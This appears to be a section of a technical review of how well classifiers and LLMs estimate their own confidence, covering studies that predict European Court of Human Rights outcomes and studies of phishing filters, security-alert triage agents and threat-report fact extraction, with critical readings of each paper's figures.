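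Researchers have examined the confidence of case-outcome classifiers as well as their accuracy. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with 9,000 from 2001 to 2016 for training, 1,000 for development, and 1,000 from 2017 to 2019 for testing. The classifiers had three tasks: to identify which of 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant accused a state of violating, to identify which ones the Court found it had violated, and to do the second task with the list of accusations already given. For each task, the study combined five language models, four training methods and four confidence scores into 80 configurations.

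The largest model, LexLM-Large, was the most accurate. Its confidence predicted its own errors less well than the smaller version's did on both tasks about violations, but better than any other model's did on the task about accusations. Santosh and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be overconfident, but they tested only one large model.

They also evaluated only error ranking, using the area under the risk-coverage curve and two measures of how often a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one. So the results don't show whether the larger model's confidence scores were calibrated.

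In another comparison too, more accurate models were not always better at ranking errors. A model trained on American and Indian legal texts was less accurate than ordinary BERT, but its confidence was the best guide to errors among the smaller models. Models previously trained on judgments of the European Court were more accurate but ranked errors less well. Santosh and colleagues suspect that these models had picked up accidental clues from the judgments.

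Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off, ranked errors better than the softmax probability on every task and every measure. The advantage was clearer than Khallaf and Sharoff found on familiar texts. The extra computation is manageable for a firm that assesses a few dozen claims a month.

Another method penalises the model during training whenever it is more confident in an answer with a larger error than in one with a smaller error. This improved error ranking on all three tasks without noticeably reducing accuracy. Training the model directly to reduce calibration error made both its confidence estimates and its accuracy worse.

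### Facts written after the decision

These results may not carry over to new claims, because the facts come from the judgments. As Santosh and colleagues acknowledge, the Court often doesn't finalise its statement of facts until it knows the outcome. If the judges have decided that the police failed to investigate a death properly, for example, they may describe each missed interview and lost exhibit in detail, and a classifier can learn that such detail usually means a violation. A lawyer with a new client has only the client's account and some papers, which don't contain this clue.

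Relying on the Court's wording could harm a classifier's confidence scores more than its accuracy. Such a classifier might give a high score to a client's dramatic account for the wrong reason, and recalibrating it on old judgments would not reveal this error. Santosh and colleagues therefore describe the task as classifying past cases rather than predicting future ones, and they do not recommend using such classifiers in courts.

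### When the judges disagree

The Court's judges often disagree. If four of seven judges find a violation, the dataset labels the case "violation", just as it would for a unanimous decision. A classifier that assigns the split case a 57% probability of violation matches the share of judges who found one, but a calibration test compares that probability with the binary label.

According to Santosh and colleagues, a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues was the first to use these split votes to compare a legal classifier's calibration with human disagreement. The votes provide several expert opinions on the same text, which Baan and colleagues found most datasets lack. They are still a rough measure, because seven votes can't distinguish a 55% case from a 60% one, and judges who have discussed a case together don't vote independently.

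If a middling score means that the judges would probably split, having a senior lawyer reread the file won't make the outcome much more certain, so the firm should tell the client that the case could go either way.

### How combining evidence ruined calibration

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* tested two much larger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on cases from the same court. For each case, each LLM gave a probability that the Court had found at least one violation. It also scored each paragraph of the facts by how strongly it pointed towards a violation. The study then combined the paragraph scores, either by averaging them or by "evidence fusion", which uses formulas for adding up separate pieces of evidence. For comparison, it did the same with scores from a simple model that only counts words and short phrases.

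The LLMs scored 200 cases, half of which involved a violation. The AUROC here measures how well the scores separate violations from non-violations, so it is not error-detection AUROC.

| Approach | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | ECE, Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's probability for the whole case | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| LLM's paragraph scores, averaged | not given | not given | 0.160 | 0.125 |
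| LLM's paragraph scores, fused | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |

Word counts had an AUROC of 0.837 with averaging and 0.831 with fusion. All the approaches scored close to 0.83, and with only 200 cases, each figure is uncertain by about 0.05 or more, so none is clearly the best. Counting words did as well as two of the strongest LLMs of the time. This may be because the Court's wording reveals the outcome, in which case understanding the law adds little.

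Fusion more than doubled the calibration error for both models. The part of it that the paper blames most starts from the odds of a violation in the training cases and updates them with each paragraph:

odds of violation = prior odds × (odds from paragraph 1 / prior odds) × … × (odds from paragraph K / prior odds)

The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases, so the prior odds are 0.898 / 0.102, or 8.8. A paragraph that the LLM scores at 0.70 has odds of 2.3. Dividing by 8.8 gives 0.27, so this paragraph cuts the odds of a violation by almost three-quarters, even though its score is above 0.5.

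The study told the models to use the whole range from 0 to 1, so a neutral paragraph probably scored close to 0.5. The division makes sense only if a neutral paragraph scores 0.898. As with the base-rate correction for phishing emails, removing a base rate from a raw LLM score requires knowing which base rate the score contains, and fusion applied the division to every paragraph without this information.

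In one real case, national courts had rejected a man's claim to be recognised as a child's father because he had brought it too late. The European Court found a violation. Opus 4.8 gave the nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97 and the whole case 0.70. The paragraph scores averaged 0.79, but the fusion formula gave 0.12. For a longer case with 25 paragraphs that all scored 0.80, the formula would give an absurdly low probability of a violation, about one in 40 million.

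Fusion pushes long cases towards "no violation" because the formula multiplies by the prior odds once but divides by them once per paragraph. The paper says that fusion pulls the scores towards the more common outcome, but its own example shows the opposite. During development, one version gave 96% of cases a probability of 0.000. On a sample where half the cases are violations, a classifier that gave every case this probability would be right half the time with almost total confidence, for an ECE of about 0.5, which is close to the observed 0.46.

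Averaging the paragraph scores avoids the problem. The study also tried weakening the combined evidence according to the number of paragraphs, which brought the paternity case back to 0.69. It dropped another fusion method, Dempster–Shafer, which can assign some of each paragraph's weight to "don't know". With about 20 or more paragraphs, that method gave very confident answers, about three-quarters of which were wrong.

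### A rule that decides one case in seven

The paper nevertheless argues that its system is useful for choosing which cases to send to a lawyer. The tuned version of the system recalibrates the scores, sets a separate threshold for each outcome, and uses upper bounds on the error rate to keep it below 5% among the cases decided automatically. The study tested this version on all 1,000 cases, 89.8% of which were violations. It randomly split the cases in half 200 times, each time setting the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other.

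| Rule | Auto-decided | Accuracy on those cases | Wrong auto-decisions, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "violation" | 100% | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| Untuned system | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| Tuned system | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% |

Answering "violation" in every case would have been more accurate than the untuned system was on the cases it decided. The tuned system did better, but it left 86% of the cases for lawyers to read.

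The last figure is a share of all cases by the paper's definition, although the summary's wording, "0.5% of errors escaping unreviewed", suggests a share of errors. The system was wrong in 3.2% of the cases it decided. It sent 96.3% of its potential errors to a lawyer, but sending a random 86% of cases would catch 86% of them.

About 140 of the 1,000 cases would be decided automatically, four or five of them wrongly. The true error rate could easily be 7%. Repeating the split 200 times doesn't rule that out, because every split uses the same 1,000 cases.

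Errors also exceeded the limit too often for the less common outcome, cases without a violation. This happened in 46% of the splits, when the rule was supposed to allow it in only 5%. The paper attributes this to the small number of such cases. Half of the data contains only about 51 of them, and even if all 51 were classified correctly, the strongest claim they could support is an error rate under 5.7%. In these cases, a prediction of "violation" would lead a client to pay for a claim that fails.

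This test probably reveals little about Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, because they scored only the balanced sample of 200 cases and the results for all 1,000 seem to come from the word-counting model. On the 200 cases, fusion without Dempster–Shafer sent about 87% of the LLMs' potential errors to a lawyer, up from 68% with the LLMs' own probabilities. It caught more errors because it deferred more cases, which cut the share decided automatically from 51–59% to about 21%. Dividing the paper's average error figures by these shares suggests that 20% to 22% of the fused system's automatic decisions were wrong, compared with 12% to 14% for the LLMs' own probabilities.

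The paper's only author works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, and recommends that firms build this kind of triage system, though he openly reports the failures, including the one for the less common outcome. A firm would still need independent evidence before using such a system to turn clients away. It could record a prediction for each new claim, using only the documents available at the time, and later compare it with the judgment. It would also have to measure its own base rate, because the study included only cases that had reached a judgment, and the 89.8% may be far too high for the claims that arrive at a lawyer's office.

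## Security: phishing, alerts and threat reports

A security team that closes an alert about a real attack may never learn of its mistake, because the attacker stays quiet. This makes its predictions harder to check than a law firm's, which can eventually be compared with the judgment. *CORTEX* (2025) quotes an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A team that waits that long for the true label will be testing its confidence scores on attacks that are eight months old.

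Security teams use classifiers and LLMs to judge emails that employees report as suspicious and to sort the alerts that monitoring software raises about activity on a company's computers. They also use them to extract facts from threat reports, in which security companies and researchers describe who attacked whom and how.

| Task | Cost of a missed threat | Cost of a false alarm | What an analyst does with a deferred case |
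|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reported emails | Colleagues with the same email stay exposed | A genuine invoice waits | Reads the email and checks the sender and links |
| Sorting alerts | An intruder keeps working inside the network | An analyst investigates harmless activity | Searches the logs around the alert |
| Extracting facts | The company leaves open a hole that attackers are using | Staff patch the wrong program or blame the wrong group | Compares the fact with the report's text |

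Deferring a case to an analyst helps only if an analyst has time to review it. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate emails creates about 500 false alarms a day. The filter in *CyberCane* (2026) also has a "needs review" outcome, and with the same 1% limit on false alarms, it would send another 7% of legitimate emails to analysts. That is nearly 3,500 more emails a day, or about 115 hours of reading at two minutes each.

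*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) sets a cost-based threshold for alerts. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the team should escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. The threshold doesn't account for analysts' time. If the alerts above 9% need more hours than the analysts have, the effective threshold is the point where they stop reading, and the team needs the same ranking and written fallback as a short-staffed fraud desk.

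### Phishing studies that measured confidence

*Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (Lin, Liu and Fan, 2025) used token probability to choose between the answers of three small models, but measured the result by accuracy, precision and recall. Two other studies did measure calibration. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) tested three models on five email collections. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compared the commercial decision model Jev with three LLMs on 1,500 emails. Both teams list only university affiliations.

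| Model | Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Part of its answer, then temperature scaling | 96.6% | 0.030 |
| Llama-3-8B | Part of its answer, then temperature scaling | 95.5% | 0.034 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Softmax, then temperature scaling | 93.8% | 0.043 |
| Jev 1.13 | Its own probability | 79.7% | 0.159 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Stated confidence | 78.9% | 0.162 |
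| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Stated confidence | 76.2% | 0.183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Stated confidence | 72.8% | 0.218 |

The older models in the top three rows probably look better because their test was easier. They received whole emails, and Ganiuly and Smaiyl recalibrated their scores on emails from the same collections. The four systems in the other study received only the sender's address, the subject line and a few facts such as the number of spelling mistakes, and nobody recalibrated their scores. So temperature scaling can achieve an ECE of 0.03 when new emails resemble old ones, but a team that uses an LLM's raw percentages shouldn't expect an error that low.

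In both studies the more accurate model always has the lower ECE, although Ganiuly and Smaiyl conclude that reliability varies independently of accuracy. They also combine calibration and two kinds of stability into a single index, but the value they report for DeBERTa is 0.937 and their formula gives 0.927, so the separate measures are safer to use. Jev's lead over Nemotron is about 11 emails in a single run.

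Phishing makes up a much larger share of the test sets than of an inbox. Ganiuly and Smaiyl describe one of their five collections, gathered by their own group, as balanced, and 49% of the emails in the Jev study were phishing. Jev caught 98% of those but also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails. If one email in 1,000 were phishing, about one in 390 flagged emails would be phishing at the same rates. The base-rate correction could adjust Jev's probabilities for such an inbox, but it wouldn't make phishing and legitimate emails easier to tell apart. The Jev study also used a public dataset with no record of how the emails were labeled.

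Neither study lists error-detection AUROC or selective risk among its measures, so a team can't tell from them how many errors it would catch by deferring its least confident answers.

### A limit on false alarms

Bista and colleagues limit false alarms directly, with a version of class-conditional conformal prediction that uses only legitimate emails. They score 2,000 of these for suspiciousness and compare each new email with them:

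p = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / (2,000 + 1)

If 9 of the 2,000 legitimate emails look at least as suspicious as the new email, p is 10 / 2,001, or 0.5%. A team that flags every email with a p of 1% or less will flag at most 1% of legitimate emails on average, if new legitimate emails are exchangeable with the 2,000. Bista and colleagues propose clearing emails with a p above 10%, sending those between 1% and 10% to an analyst, sending those between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist, and automatically blocking the rest.

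They compared this with an ordinary threshold, chosen on a separate validation set to meet the same 1% limit. "Caught" here refers to all unwanted email, because 71% of the emails the classifiers were supposed to flag were spam and 29% were phishing.

| Classifier | Different scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | Caught | False alarms, conformal threshold | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
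| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The LLMs did poorly because they gave many emails the same few scores, which left few thresholds to choose from. GPT-4o could be set to flag either 1.5% of legitimate emails or 0.1%, with nothing in between. Only the lower setting met the limit on false alarms, and it missed 44% of unwanted emails. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference to either LLM because they can't separate emails with the same raw score. Averaging three GPT-4o answers, generated with some randomness, produced 105 different scores and raised the share of unwanted emails caught from 56% to 73%, while flagging 0.5% of legitimate emails.

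The comparison is probably unfair to ordinary thresholds. A threshold that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would be unlikely to flag 4% of similar test emails by chance, so Claude's excess false alarms may come from how the method treated tied scores. At a base rate of 2%, the conformal threshold cut BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, but the ordinary threshold had already met the 1% limit. A team could have got much the same reduction by setting a lower limit.

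These collections also contain ordinary mail. Employees report emails that look suspicious to them, so legitimate reported emails would tend to score higher than ordinary mail, and more than 1% of them might exceed the threshold. A team that sorts reported emails should calibrate on reported emails that analysts have cleared.

### Alerts and the analysts who read them

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM can do an analyst's first check of a security alert. The researchers replayed four days of activity on a simulated company network, including a multi-stage attack, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. GPT-4.1 searched the logs for each alert, then closed it or escalated it to an analyst. The researchers compared five systems that organised this work in familiar ways with their own system, AIDA.

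| System | Escalated | Attack alerts missed | Attacks among closed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with a few searches | 11% | 91 of 225 (40%) | 8% |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 8.5% | 122 of 225 (54%) | 11% |
| Model verifies its own answer | 11% | 158 of 225 (70%) | 14% |
| AIDA | 18.4% | 7 of 225 (3%) | 0.7% |

AIDA's coverage was therefore 81.6% and its selective risk 0.7%. Attacks caused 18.0% of the alerts, so any system that escalated a smaller share had to miss some attack alerts. The five familiar systems escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%. A manager who compared them on workload alone would have picked the majority vote, which missed 122 attack alerts.

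The familiar systems often treated a search with no results as evidence that nothing was wrong. One that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when they found some. Asking the model to check its own answer corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

In AIDA, one LLM agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent may close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

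The benchmark was easier than these results suggest. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed 7 and raised 12. A team wouldn't know in advance which rules to choose, but the test still gives little evidence of how AIDA would handle more varied attacks. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone missed as many attacks as the full system (4 of 54) while processing less than a fifth as much text. The other two agents mainly removed false alarms. On a second simulated network, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts.

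If a company had 20,000 alerts a day, 1% of them from attacks, AIDA would, based on its error rates, leave about 430 for analysts, more than half of them false alarms, and miss about six attack alerts. At 11 cents an alert, the LLM would cost about $2,200 a day.

AIDA's agents output a confidence level with their findings, but the deciding agent doesn't apply a threshold to it. That may be wise, because in one example the first agent labelled a series of ordinary mail logins an attack with 95% confidence.

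*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a confidence threshold. Without it, LLMs closed about 90% of the false alarms but also 21 to 31 of the 59 attack alerts. For the model that closed 31, the researchers then allowed closure only when its confidence was at least 0.9 and its risk estimate was below 0.9. This kept 14 of the 31 attack alerts open but added 4.6 false alarms a day. The other 17 met both conditions, so the model was at least 90% confident in more than half of its wrong closures.

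Base rates make such results hard to compare. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real threats, about the same share as AIDA, yet 5.6% of the cases it closed were real threats. Most of the difference from AIDA is because threats made up 60% of the *SIR-Bench* test. *SIR-Bench* also puts human analysts' detection rate at 85% to 90% under time pressure, so they can still miss an escalated attack.

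### Facts from threat reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three LLMs on 350 full threat reports averaging 3,009 words. The models had to identify the group behind the attack, the campaign (the group plus a starting date), the software vulnerabilities it exploited and how the attackers got in. Full reports are confusing because they also mention other groups and earlier attacks.

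The study reports an overall precision of 0.76, which matches Gemini's average without worked examples in its instructions. GPT-4o's average was only 0.70. Earlier studies had reported 0.83 to 0.89 on passages of 18 to 106 words. Passage length may explain much of the gap, but those studies also used different models and asked for different facts. All three models named the group with a precision of at least 0.87, but they missed 10% to 13% of the vulnerabilities, and about three in ten of those they listed were wrong. A company that patched from these lists would leave some vulnerabilities open and waste time on wrong entries.

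Only GPT-4o returned token probabilities, so Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration for that model alone. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each field to get that field's confidence score.

| Fact | Wrong answers | Brier score | ECE | ECE with worked examples | ECE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 28% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Group | 13% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
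| Vulnerability | 33% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Way in | 47% | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The first three columns of figures are for GPT-4o without examples or fine-tuning. In the top three rows, the Brier score and ECE are both close to the share of wrong answers. This happens when a model gives every answer a confidence near 100%, so the study appears to be right that GPT-4o is overconfident. The pattern also suggests that few wrong answers had low confidence scores, so a deferral threshold would catch few of them. In the last row, the Brier score is too high for the ECE of 0.13, which allows a Brier score of about 0.4 at most. The two measures may have been calculated over different answers.

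Worked examples raised ECE for all four facts, and fine-tuning raised it for three. But the fine-tuning results need checking, because GPT-4o and Mistral have identical precision, recall and F1 on every fact.

Mezzi and colleagues also asked each model the same questions ten times, with randomness set to its minimum. Average precision and recall varied within intervals at most 0.02 wide. When the models had to describe a group from memory instead of from a report, the widest interval was 0.06. The researchers call this inconsistent, but 0.02 is small. The average is also the wrong measure, because an analyst needs to know how often the answer for one report changes. A model could name different vulnerabilities for the same report each time and still get the same share right.

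The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024 and several generations old. A team should repeat the test on the model it plans to use before treating these figures as evidence for or against that model. Even a calibrated score would measure only likelihood, as ICD 203 uses the term, and the analyst would still have to judge the quality of the report's evidence.

### Opponents who rewrite their texts

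Unlike a bank's honest customers, attackers change their wording in response to the filter. They drop the messages it blocks, because those earn them nothing, and keep the ones it wrongly lets through.

Suppose a team's filter missed none of 299 past phishing emails, enough to claim a miss rate under 1%. A new campaign then sends one email to each of 400 employees. The filter misses all 400 because it scores their wording as harmless, and labelling another 10,000 old emails would not have helped.

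Ganiuly and Smaiyl found that rewording an email can change its label. They used software to reword emails while keeping most of the meaning, and GPT-4 kept its label for only 84% of the most heavily reworded ones. They did not choose the changes to deceive the filter, so a determined attacker could change more labels.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used data from a real company to test triage instructions developed on past alerts against later ones. For each of four kinds of alert, an LLM system revised its instructions until it missed none of the threats among 100 past alerts. On 150 later alerts of each kind, the system still caught every threat for three kinds, but only 81% for the fourth. Changes in attacks may not be the cause, because companies also change what they treat as a threat, and the labels were analysts' decisions. The successes are also weak evidence. One of the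 four later sets contained only five threats, and catching all five would be compatible with missing up to 45% in the long run.

A limit on false alarms is more robust than a limit on missed threats. Bista and colleagues point out that attackers who rewrite phishing emails change how many the filter catches, but not how often it flags legitimate ones. Their false-alarm limit can still fail when legitimate mail changes. When they calibrated BERT on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, it flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails, twice the limit. If 3% of a company's legitimate mail changes, for example after a switch of payroll provider, false alarms could rise from 1% to 4% at worst. Malicious emails mislabeled as legitimate in the calibration set could also invalidate the guarantee, so analysts should confirm the "legitimate" labels.

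One response is to reject unfamiliar cases, as some malware detection systems have done. Transcend (2017) and its successor Transcendent (2022) compared each new program with earlier programs in the class the detector had assigned it, and rejected the detector's decision if the program fitted that class poorly. This helps when a new attack looks unfamiliar, but a phishing email that closely resembles ordinary business mail will pass this check.

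A team can measure how well its filter catches new attacks by calibrating it on campaigns that began before a certain date and testing it on later ones, counting each campaign once however many emails it contained. If there are 20 later campaigns and the filter catches them all, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than about 14% of similar campaigns.
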